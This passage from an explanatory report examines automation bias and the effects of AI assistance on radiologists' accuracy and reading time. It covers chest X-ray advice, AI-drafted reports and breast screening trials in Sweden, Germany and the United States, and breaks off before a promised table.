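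The radiologists' accuracy fell by 2.9 points when the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too high, but rose by 2.7 points when it was too low by the same amount. An underestimate can help because the radiologists tended to overestimate. For example, if the panel's probability is 40%, the radiologist's is 60% and the AI's is 15%, moving the radiologist's estimate part of the way towards the AI's brings it closer to the panel's.

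These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the error, because the AI probably made its largest errors on unusual images. The researchers suggest a further experiment with artificial predictions, so that different radiologists could see different advice on the same X-ray.

### Why inexperienced readers stood out in the smaller experiments

The least experienced readers in Munich and Cologne followed wrong AI results most. The chest X-ray data do not contradict this, because an average benefit combines a reader's gains from good advice with the losses from bad advice. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases. A novice gains 4 points of accuracy in those cases and loses 36 in the others, while an expert gains 1 point and loses 9. Neither has a net benefit, although the AI's errors reduce the novice's accuracy four times as much.

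The Munich and Cologne researchers used many wrong results and reported the responses to them separately. But the analysis of experience in the chest X-ray data pooled all the AI's predictions, and very large errors were rare. Agarwal and colleagues have made the data public, so researchers could check whether less experienced radiologists moved further towards the AI's estimate when it was much too high.

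The participants also differed in experience. In the chest X-ray experiment, the less experienced group included everyone at or below the median of six years. The inexperienced readers in Munich had spent 6 to 12 months in neuroradiology. If susceptibility to automation bias falls mainly during the first year or two of practice, a comparison above and below six years would largely miss the decline.

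The form of the advice may also matter. The Cologne program suggested a single category, which an unsure radiologist could adopt as it was. A list of probabilities requires more interpretation, and with a score of 40% the radiologist still has to decide. Readers with little experience may rely more on advice that looks like a final answer.

Chance may also explain part of the pattern, especially in the small Munich groups. The chest X-ray experiment is a good reason not to assume that a hospital can use years in practice to identify the radiologists who need protection from AI errors.

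### Whether radiologists accept more AI results with time

The experiment could not show how radiologists adapt to AI over months of daily use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI program for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung. Over more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the program's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. The share of positive results they rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. Individual radiologists ranged from rejecting half of the positive results to accepting nearly all of them.

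If the radiologists were mostly rejecting good advice early on, they learned to use the program better. But rejections would also fall if automation bias grew or the software improved. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need an independent assessment of the scans on which radiologist and program disagreed.

Follow-up scans are only a partial substitute. When radiologists had diagnosed an embolism against the program's advice, the radiologist and the program agreed that there was no embolism on 54% of the follow-up scans done within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses were probably false alarms, but treatment can also clear a clot within that time, and doctors do not choose patients for a second scan at random.

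## Checking chest X-ray reports drafted by AI

The embolism program gave radiologists a single result, and CheXpert gave them a list of probabilities. Newer programs write a complete draft report, which the radiologist checks, edits and signs. Mosaic Clinical Technologies said in a press release, *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports*, that its programs had drafted reports for nearly 8 million examinations by 22 October 2026.

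Most radiologists who have tested AI-drafted reports worked faster with them, and their final reports were on average about as good as those they wrote without drafts, or better. Researchers have seldom counted how many of a draft's errors remain after a radiologist has checked it.

### From judging a mark to editing a text

When AI marks a spot on an X-ray, the radiologist has to decide whether that spot is abnormal. A drafted report contains many statements, and the radiologist has to compare each of them with the image. If the draft mentions a small pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) that isn't there, the radiologist knows where to look. If the draft misses a finding, it gives no location to check, and often it states that the finding is absent, for example with "No pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung). To catch the omission, the radiologist has to search the whole image as if there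 were no draft.

Some displays make this difference larger. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) highlighted every abnormal finding in its draft reports, including the false ones. An invented nodule therefore stood out, but when a draft missed a nodule, the reader saw only an ordinary sentence about normal lungs.

Unedited drafts often omit findings, though hardly more often than radiologists' own reports do. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers noted a missed finding in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports. For false findings, the rates were 11.3% and 9.7%. A program can also do much worse on one kind of finding. SimonMed (2026), an American imaging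 company, tested a drafting program that detected only 62.6% of lung nodules at first and 80.8% after the company retrained it on data from its own patients.

Radiologists might also find fluent, confident prose more persuasive than a mark or category. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### Time spent writing and time spent looking

An AI draft can save time by reducing how much the radiologist types or dictates, which is harmless, or how long they look at the image, which may be harmful. The total time from opening the case to signing the report can't be used to separate these savings, because radiologists usually alternate between looking and writing.

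Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, tracked the eye movements of eight readers at University Hospital Aachen. The readers reported on the same 35 chest X-rays in three sessions at least two weeks apart. In the first they typed free text, in the second they filled in a template with a menu for each finding, and in the third an AI program had already filled in the template. The four novices were two medical students and two residents with little training in X-rays. The other four were residents who had each reported at least 1,789 chest X-rays.

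The table gives mean seconds per X-ray.

| | Free text | Empty template | Template filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices: total time | 114.0 | 51.0 | 31.1 |
| Novices: eyes on the X-ray | 38.4 | 25.5 | 12.9 |
| Novices: eyes on the report | 19.1 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| More experienced: total time | 62.2 | 23.6 | 18.8 |
| More experienced: eyes on the X-ray | 11.9 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| More experienced: eyes on the report | 14.8 | 4.5 | 5.2 |

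The remaining time probably includes looking at the keyboard and moments when the tracker lost the reader's gaze.

Most of the saving came from the template, which cut the novices' time by 63 seconds without AI. The AI entries saved another 20 seconds. Anyone comparing AI drafts with reports typed from scratch could easily attribute both savings to the AI.

With the AI entries, the novices saved another 20 seconds, nearly 13 of them by looking less at the X-ray. The more experienced readers saved about 5 seconds and looked at the X-ray for as long as before. Each group had only four readers, so these results are only suggestive, and the differences in gaze between the empty and the filled-in template were not statistically significant. The AI session also came last, when everyone had already seen the X-rays twice.

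Although the novices looked less, their reports agreed more closely with a panel of six radiologists. Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.54 with the empty template to 0.71 with the AI entries. The AI alone reached 0.81, so a reader who accepted every entry without looking would have scored higher still. Khoobi and colleagues did not report gaze or accuracy separately for correct and wrong entries, so their results don't show whether the novices looked longer when an entry was wrong.

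Readers using the template also focused on the findings it listed and looked less at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the heart and lungs. A draft with the same headings could have a similar effect, and a radiologist who checked it line by line might never look for a finding that had no heading.

### Planted errors in chest CT drafts

Acosta and colleagues ran one of the few experiments with errors planted in drafts, though they used chest CT rather than X-rays. One board-certified radiologist and two residents reported on 20 scans, starting from a draft for about half of the readings and from the usual template for a normal scan for the rest. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original radiologists' reports, and in half of the cases the researchers had it insert one to three errors, such as a false finding or an omission.

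With AI drafts, median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds, or 24%. Both conditions started from prepared text, so having a template does not explain the saving. But one reader's mean time rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds. Readers also differed in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, where one of three radiologists wrote 27% faster with AI and another was 9% slower, though the slowdown could be due to chance.

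An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per final report with drafts and 0.38 without, or about eight errors in 30 reports and eleven in 29. The difference was not statistically significant. Acosta and colleagues counted all errors in the final reports and did not say how many had been planted in the drafts.

Judging roughly from their figures, about 15 of the 30 assisted readings would have started from a faulty draft, so the readers encountered between 15 and 45 planted errors. If all of these were clinically significant and all eight remaining errors were planted, the readers corrected 7 of 15 at worst and 37 of 45 at best, which is too wide a range to show whether they checked the drafts well. The researchers analysed faulty and correct drafts separately and found no significant difference from ordinary reporting for either, but they published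 no separate times or error counts for the two kinds.

### Five radiologists with the same drafts

Eun Kyoung Hong of Mass General Brigham in Boston led a larger reader study, published in *Radiology* in 2025. Five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without draft reports from the AI program AIRead. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study*, average reading time fell 42% with the drafts, from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds.

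The researchers assessed accuracy on 258 of the X-rays. With AI drafts, sensitivity rose from 56.8% to 74.7% for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and from 77.7% to 87.4% for pleural lesions. For lung nodules, sensitivity was 86.7% without drafts. Diagnostic Imaging also gives a figure of 80%, but attributes it to assisted readings in one passage and to the software in another.

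Across all abnormalities, the radiologists performed more alike with AI drafts. Their sensitivities ranged from 54.2% to 80.7% without drafts and from 71.1% to 80.8% with them, so the least sensitive radiologist gained at least 16.9 percentage points. Specificity ranged from 84.9% to 93.4% without drafts, but nobody exceeded 87.3% with them, so the radiologist who had raised the fewest false alarms raised more with drafts, losing at least 6 points of specificity.

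One X-ray shows how a draft can change a report. Three of the five radiologists noted a nodule when they read it without the draft. The draft mentioned scattered "granulomatous calcifications", which are usually harmless scars. With the draft, four radiologists included the calcifications and only one kept the nodule. Leaving out the nodule removed a false alarm if the draft was right, or a finding that needed follow-up if it was wrong.

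These results describe the final reports as a whole, so they don't show how many of the program's errors the radiologists left in. The average reading times also combine the times for correct and faulty drafts.

Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) reports that reading times fell by about a quarter in a related study by Hong's group, which used 756 chest X-rays and a different program. The share of drafts that the radiologists approved unchanged also rose during the study. Hong and colleagues, quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, see this as a sign of growing confidence and call for research on how that confidence affects decisions. As with the embolism program, the trend could reflect justified trust or less careful checking.

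### Drafts in daily use

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, followed radiologists at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in the United States, as they began using AI drafts for real patients. The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays reported with a draft, mostly of the chest, with the same number reported earlier by the same radiologists. Mean documentation time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, while radiologists who did not use the program showed no such change. The users were not randomly chosen, and they selected the template containing the draft themselves, so they may have used it more for straightforward cases.

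In the median chest report, radiologists replaced, added or deleted a number of words equal to 31% of the AI draft's length. This is some evidence that they didn't accept the drafts blindly, but many edits may have been stylistic, and a radiologist can rewrite half of a draft without noticing what it omits.

Colleagues rated the quality of 800 reports, half from each period, without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones, but they could only correct errors that someone had noticed. Neither measure shows how many draft errors remained in the final reports, and Huang and colleagues did not compare documentation times for correct and faulty drafts.

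### How an unchanged average can hide missed errors

Suppose radiologists report on 1,000 X-rays, and 50 of the AI drafts contain a serious error. The invented counts below show how many final reports have a serious error.

| | 950 X-rays with a correct draft | 50 X-rays with a faulty draft | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists write their own reports | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Radiologists edit the drafts | 20 | 20 | 40 |

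Radiologists make a serious error in 4% of reports whether they work alone or edit the program's draft. On the 50 X-rays that the program got wrong, however, they reach a correct report 80% of the time when working alone and only 60% of the time when editing the draft, a difference of ten errors. The overall rate is the same because correct drafts prevent ten errors on the other X-rays.

Even without that benefit, a peer review of typical size would probably miss the decline. A sample of 400 assisted reports, as in the Northwestern study, would include about 20 faulty drafts at this rate. Eight errors would remain uncorrected instead of four, raising the share of reports with a serious error from 4% to 5%. Detecting that increase reliably would take about 6,700 reports in each group.

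If the total number and severity of errors are unchanged, patients are on average no worse off. But that total depends on how often the program makes mistakes. If an update doubled the number of faulty drafts, report quality would fall more than the hospital's earlier figures suggested. To measure how often radiologists catch faulty drafts, researchers could test them with correct and faulty drafts for the same X-ray, as the Ankara experiment did with risk estimates.

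In a small test reported in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026), one radiologist checked 100 AI-written reports against their X-rays and found clinically significant errors in eight. Two weeks later, the radiologist checked them again with a record of the program's reasoning about each region of the image, and found errors in the same eight and in three more. If all eleven had real errors, the radiologist missed at least 27% of the faulty reports on the first check. The median time per report rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds. The radiologist may have found the extra errors because of the reasoning, the additional time or the second reading.

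Experience may help radiologists catch errors in text. In a 2024 experiment, Gertz and colleagues inserted 150 errors into 100 ordinary reports, according to RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, while attending radiologists and residents each found 80.0%, according to Health Tech World's *GPT-4 matches radiologists in detecting errors in radiology reports*. Each level had only two radiologists, so one careful reader could explain the gap. The errors included spelling mistakes and left-right confusion, which a reader can sometimes notice from the text alone, whereas an omission in an AI draft is usually apparent only from the image.

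### Fewer omissions and faster warnings

Radiologists also overlook findings when they write their own reports, and a draft can help them catch some of these. Suppose a radiologist and a program each miss 18% of findings. If their misses were unrelated, only about 3% of findings would be missed by both. A radiologist who searched the image fully and kept every correct addition from the draft could get close to a 3% miss rate. The gain would be smaller if the radiologist and the program tended to miss the same findings, as with the older mammography software.

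Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* suggests that radiologists' reports omit many findings that AI drafts could include. The company ran its programs on 100,000 chest X-rays that radiologists had already reported without AI. Expert reviewers, who did not know whether a finding came from the program or the radiologist, confirmed enough additional findings to raise detection by an average of 43.4% across ten conditions, and by 46.5% for pneumothorax. The company is describing its own unfinished research, and its measure does not subtract findings that only the radiologists had reported. The original radiologists never saw the drafts, so the results don't show how many of the additions they would have accepted.

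Drafts seem to help less experienced radiologists in ordinary work too. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists reported independently on each patient, one with an AI draft and one without. The assisted reports received a mean score of 4.36 for overall quality, compared with 4.12 for the others. Their scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.50 instead of 0.80, which suggests fewer poor reports. A senior radiologist then revised and finalised the reports, and could still catch errors that the juniors had left in.

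A larger evaluation, covering more than 20,000 images, had similar results, but the evidence is second-hand. Yesil (2026) writes in *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* that clinically significant discrepancies fell by 31% for chest X-rays and 45% for CT when clinicians used First Read, Aidoc's drafting program. Aidoc (2026) itself lists automation bias among the known risks of AI-written reports.

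A draft can also speed up care before anyone edits it. Because it describes how severe a finding is and whether it is new, software can search the text for emergencies and move those patients up the queue. Huang and colleagues tested this kind of flagging for pneumothorax, without showing the alerts to doctors. The system flagged 78 of 97,651 X-rays, and radiologists' final reports described a pneumothorax in 56 of those 78. The flags were available a median of 24 seconds after the examination, whereas radiologists notified the treating team after a median of 24.5 minutes.

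For some patients the delay was much longer. An emergency department discharged one patient with a large pneumothorax after a preliminary reading missed it, and called the patient back six hours later. The team treating another patient for suspected pneumonia learned of a pneumothorax only when the patient's oxygen level dropped, 11 hours after the X-ray.

The system flagged 24 of the 33 pneumothoraces that met its criteria and had led a radiologist to call the treating team. In the other nine cases, the draft reported no significant pneumothorax, though the radiologist had described eight of them as small, suspected or uncertain. These figures would not include a pneumothorax that both the system and the radiologist missed. When the system fails to flag an X-ray, the patient keeps an ordinary place in the queue and is no worse off than without the system, as long as the missing flag or reassuring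 draft does not lead the radiologist to look less carefully.

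## Faster reading in breast screening programmes

Researchers have studied how software affects patients, rather than test cases, by following hundreds of thousands of women through screening programmes, first in the United States and more recently in Sweden and Germany. The American results were disappointing, but radiologists in Sweden and Germany detected more cancers with AI, and the Swedish programme needed 44% fewer readings.

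### Older software in American clinics

The FDA first approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998. By 2002 US public insurers were paying for it, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied mammograms taken at community clinics from 1998 to 2002 and found that radiologists were less accurate overall with the software. Another study, published in 2011, found that radiologists who used it recalled more healthy women but did not detect a larger share of cancers or find invasive cancers at an earlier stage. Lehman and colleagues (2015) also found no gain in accuracy.

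One explanation is that the software was poor. The program in the 2004 British experiment placed about two marks per case, which would mean about 2,000 marks among 1,000 women screened. Perhaps five of those women would have cancer, so only about ten marks could show a cancer, even if the program marked every cancer in both views. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) argued in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* that designers had to pay more attention to several important issues before such programs could reach their potential. Pesapane, writing in AuntMinnieEurope, puts much of the blame on how hospitals evaluated the software and how radiologists read alongside it.

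The two explanations overlap. A poor program makes a radiologist less accurate only if she acts on its false marks or looks less carefully when it marks nothing. The lower accuracy that Fenton and colleagues found therefore suggests that the software influenced radiologists, and a program that makes more errors gives them more errors to follow. But accuracy figures for a whole population cannot show whether better software or better reading would have helped more.

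### One reader or two in the Swedish trial

In Sweden, as in much of Europe, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and the cancers detected.

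In the AI group, one radiologist read each examination that the program Transpara scored from 1 to 9, and two read each of the 7.2% that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score before they opened the images. For scores of 8 and above, the program marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were to display these marks only after reading the images. The researchers instructed them to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

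The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read. Fourteen of them had more than five years of experience, and only those with more than two years could read alone, so the trial provides little evidence about beginners.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, say they designed the procedure "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected low AI scores to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women and high scores to make them less likely to overlook cancer. The trial deliberately used an influence studied mainly as a danger in the laboratory experiments.

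The last three rows of the table come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which reports the results after two years of follow-up.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
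| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 44% reduction is in the number of readings, and almost all of it comes from examinations that only one radiologist read. Lång and colleagues did not measure reading time. They estimate that AI saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work over the first 80,000 women, assuming a rate of 50 examinations an hour in both groups. However, a radiologist who knows that nobody will check her decision may take longer. Readings with AI would have to take 79% longer on average to cancel out the saving.

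Cancer detection was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread beyond the duct or lobule where they began. The difference of seven false positives is negligible.

The benefit of AI seems to have grown during the trial. At the interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, radiologists had found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without, an increase of 20%. Subtracting these from the final totals leaves 94 and 59 among the remaining women, an increase of 57%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were getting used to the AI and perhaps trusting it more. Chance could also explain the difference between the two periods (p ≈ 0.16), and the final count may include a few cancers from the first period that doctors confirmed after the interim analysis.

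The radiologists often overruled the program, recalling only 38.9% of the women with the highest 1% of scores even though their instructions favoured recall. In the interim analysis, they recalled 189 women from this group, of whom 136 had cancer. They cleared the other 301, some of whom may have had a cancer that the program had correctly identified.

Lång and colleagues infer from the unchanged false-positive rate that access to the scores and marks did not cause harmful automation bias. But false positives can reflect only commission errors, and their total could stay the same even if false alarms rose after high scores and fell after low ones. Omission errors would be among the cancers missed at screening.

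### Interval cancers as a test of the saved effort

When everyone misses a cancer at screening, the woman gets a normal result and no biopsy, so the detection rate doesn't include her cancer. If radiologists find ten more cancers because of the AI's marks but miss five others because of its low scores, the number of detected cancers rises by five, and the detection rate doesn't show the misses. Some of the missed cancers appear later as interval cancers, which is why the Swedish researchers chose interval cancers as the trial's main outcome.

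Low-scoring examinations are the obvious place to look for such misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version of Transpara used in the trial gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers detected at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under the Swedish rules, one radiologist would have read the other 55%. A newer version gave a 10 to 93.5% of the screen-detected cancers and 44.5% of the interval cancers. The update therefore improved the scores mainly for cancers that radiologists were already finding.

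Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of missed cancers, however, because many were not visible at screening. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, reviewed the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Radiologists could see signs of cancer in only 37 of the women (31.1%), even though they knew that a cancer had followed. More careful reading could not have caught most of the rest. Some missed cancers also grow so slowly that they are not found until the next screening, so they are never counted as interval cancers.

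The interval cancer rates in the trial correspond to about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for fewer readings, so the result met their criterion for non-inferiority. Several reports, including Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), describe a reduction in interval cancers, which the trial did not establish. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers' caution that the trial was too small to show superiority. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, calls the 12% difference nonsignificant but still supports AI-assisted reading.

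The trial also could not have ruled out a moderate increase in omission errors. If 31% of the 93 interval cancers in the control group had been visible at screening, radiologists would have missed about 29 visible cancers. At the upper end of the confidence interval, the AI group would have had about 17 more interval cancers than the control group. If all 17 had been visible, the number of missed visible cancers would have risen by almost 60%. An increase that large is unlikely, because the actual difference favoured AI.

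AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than screening in the control group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers during follow-up. Counting both kinds, doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so apart from chance, the additional 65 are cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed later, for example at the next screening, or never.

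Screening can save a woman's life by finding a cancer years earlier, but it can also lead to unnecessary treatment of cancers that would never have caused symptoms. The trial gives some reason for optimism because each group had only three low-grade ductal cancers in situ, the kind least likely to become dangerous. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers larger than 2 cm (38 compared with 48), though the researchers reported this difference only descriptively.

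The additional cancers also raise the measured sensitivity, which is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. Without those 65 cancers, sensitivity in the AI group would be about 77% instead of 80.5%. That is still above the 73.8% in the control group, so there is no sign in the trial that doing fewer readings reduced overall detection.

### Normal tags and safety-net alerts in Germany

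*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose whether to use Vara, a mammogram viewer with built-in AI. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of the two submitted the report with Vara, and in 59% of that group only one did.

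Vara tagged 56.7% of examinations as "normal" in the worklist, where radiologists saw the tag before reading the images. It also selected the most suspicious 1.5%, but radiologists first read these without any warning. If a radiologist judged one of them unsuspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the decision.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rates were almost the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

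The safety net probably accounts for much of the increase. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, and doctors diagnosed 204 cancers as a result. The researchers write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have noticed some of them. Still, 204 cancers among 260,739 women is about 0.8 per 1,000, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

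More than half of the increase, 0.6 per 1,000, was ductal carcinoma in situ. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Fenton and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with the older American software. According to Lång and colleagues, detection of in situ cancers in that study rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms (p = 0.09), with no similar rise in invasive cancers. Without interval cancer rates, it is hard to tell how much of the German increase benefits patients.

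Median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds for safety-net examinations. The researchers could measure these times only in the AI group, so the figures do not show how much time the AI saved. Radiologists would probably read the tagged examinations faster anyway, because they are the clearest, and safety-net examinations include a second look, which takes extra time.

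### Which examinations radiologists chose to read with AI

Radiologists could already see the tags in the worklist, so some read the normal examinations in Vara and then switched to their usual program for the rest. They switched because Vara initially lacked a tool for enlarging all four images together, and because marks made in one program did not display properly in another during the consensus conference, where radiologists discuss suspicious cases. This switching left the AI group with a larger share of examinations tagged normal (59.4%, compared with 53.3% in the control group), so a simple comparison would have been biased against the AI.

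The researchers corrected for this with overlap weighting. They estimated how likely each examination was to be read with AI, given its tag and the radiologists involved, and gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without it. Suppose two radiologists read 80 of 100 normal examinations with AI and 20 without. Each examination read with AI gets a weight of 0.2 and each of the others 0.8, so each group has a total weight of 16. Examinations from a pair that always used AI would get a weight of zero, because that pair would have no examinations without AI for comparison.

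The correction changed the results considerably. Without it, the AI group had a detection rate of 6.4 per 1,000, compared with 6.0 in the control group, and a clearly higher recall rate, at 44.5 compared with 38.4. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the correction. When the researchers ran the same analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, detection differed by only 0.8%, although the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. The method also cannot fully correct for radiologists who switch programs because of something they have noticed in the image.

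The examinations tagged normal allow a rough check for omission errors. The table gives unadjusted rates per 1,000 tagged examinations, calculated from the published counts.

| | AI group (154,891) | Control group (107,164) |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to consensus conference | 51.9 | 50.9 |
| Recalled | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among these women, compared with the 36 expected at the control group's rate. The tag could have made them less careful, but then they should also have referred fewer of these women to the consensus conference and recalled fewer, and they did neither. The difference in cancers could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06). The comparison is also imperfect because some radiologists in the control group had probably seen the tags in the worklist, and the second radiologist in the AI group often read without Vara.

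The PRAIM researchers suggest that the tags may cause a useful automation bias, making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. The unadjusted recall rates do not support this, though differences between the radiologists in the two groups could hide such an effect.

The researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group and recalls 15% lower. The radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the 1,905 women they recalled despite normal tags. This is a strong argument for automation, but the calculation cannot show how many other cancers the tagged examinations contained.

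### General radiologists and breast specialists

In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so that reader's skill matters more. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 that included 60 general radiologists and 35 breast imaging specialists, who used DeepHealth's ProFound Pro program. The company's own account, *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), gives the general radiologists' adjusted detection rate as 3.76 per 1,000 examinations before AI and 4.99 with it, an increase of 32.7%. With AI, their rate was level with that of specialists using the same software.

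The general radiologists had a median of 19 years of experience and the specialists 11. Years in practice would therefore have been a poor predictor of who would benefit from AI in this study, and specialisation may have been a better one.

The two groups had similar detection rates, but one may still have been better at noticing the software's errors. If the software is right about most cancers, a general radiologist can match a specialist's detection rate by following it. The two may nevertheless respond very differently to a cancer it misses, just as the Cologne groups differed mainly when the suggestions were wrong.

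Pesapane contrasts this study with the NHS experiment published a week earlier, in which unassisted readers had a sensitivity 32 percentage points higher for cancers the software had missed. He thinks the person reading with the AI explains the difference. A simpler explanation is that the two studies counted different cancers. Suppose a program marks 90 of 100 cancers. If radiologists lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the other ten, they miss about three more. They still find more cancers overall if the marks help them find four more of the 90. Both results could therefore occur with the same radiologists and the same program.

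### Several changes at once

A screening programme that introduces AI usually changes more than what the radiologist sees. The Swedish trial removed most second readings, sorted the examinations by risk, added scores and marks, and gave radiologists instructions on when to recall women. Its result reflects the combined effect of these changes. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. If the trial lost that many by dropping second readings, the other changes must have added about 1.8 per 1,000 to produce the net gain of 1.4.

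Such a total could hide a substantial automation bias. In the interim analysis, radiologists found 36 cancers among the women with scores of 1 to 9. Suppose the reassuring scores had led them to overlook a third of the visible cancers in this group. They would have missed 18, and without this effect the AI group would have had 262 detected cancers instead of 244. Both numbers are well above the 203 in the control group, so the trial would have favoured AI either way.

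*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which the radiologists did not see the AI's results during their own readings, so the software could not bias those readings. Instead, the AI could send an examination to the consensus conference. Hernström and colleagues note that in two studies of roughly this kind, detection rose by only 4% to 5% when AI joined a single radiologist. The much larger gain in their own trial might mean that showing radiologists the AI results does more good than harm. But the comparison does not settle this, because the studies also used different programs and different rules for when the AI could flag an examination.

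Software and thresholds can change even within a study. Vara's developers updated the product ten times during PRAIM and the underlying AI models three times. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's program in the NHS. It estimates from past examinations that replacing the second reader with AI would cut reading time by 32% and raise detection by 17.7%. When the researchers ran the program at 12 sites without letting it affect care, its scores had shifted so much that they needed to recalibrate the threshold.

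Simulations on past examinations are also limited because they hold the radiologists' behaviour fixed. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian analysis in which AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers detected at screening. The radiologists had decided without knowing the AI's scores, and they might decide differently if they saw a low score indicating that cancer was unlikely.

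Researchers could isolate automation bias by keeping the Swedish procedure and randomly hiding the score from the radiologist in half of the single readings. The program, the thresholds and the number of readers would be the same in both groups. If visible scores lowered detection by a third, as in the hypothetical example above, the trial would need about 80,000 women per group for an 80% chance of finding the difference.

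## What a shorter reading time shows about error checking

In the Swedish screening trial, most of the saved work came from dropping second readings. In Munich, individual readings became 24% shorter on average. Radiologists can shorten a reading with or without cutting back on their checks of the software, and the total time may be the same either way.

### The parts of a reading

A radiologist's reading time consists of searching the image, inspecting the software's marks, deciding what each suspicious spot is and documenting the result. The table shows a hypothetical 180-second reading and two ways AI could shorten it to 150 seconds.

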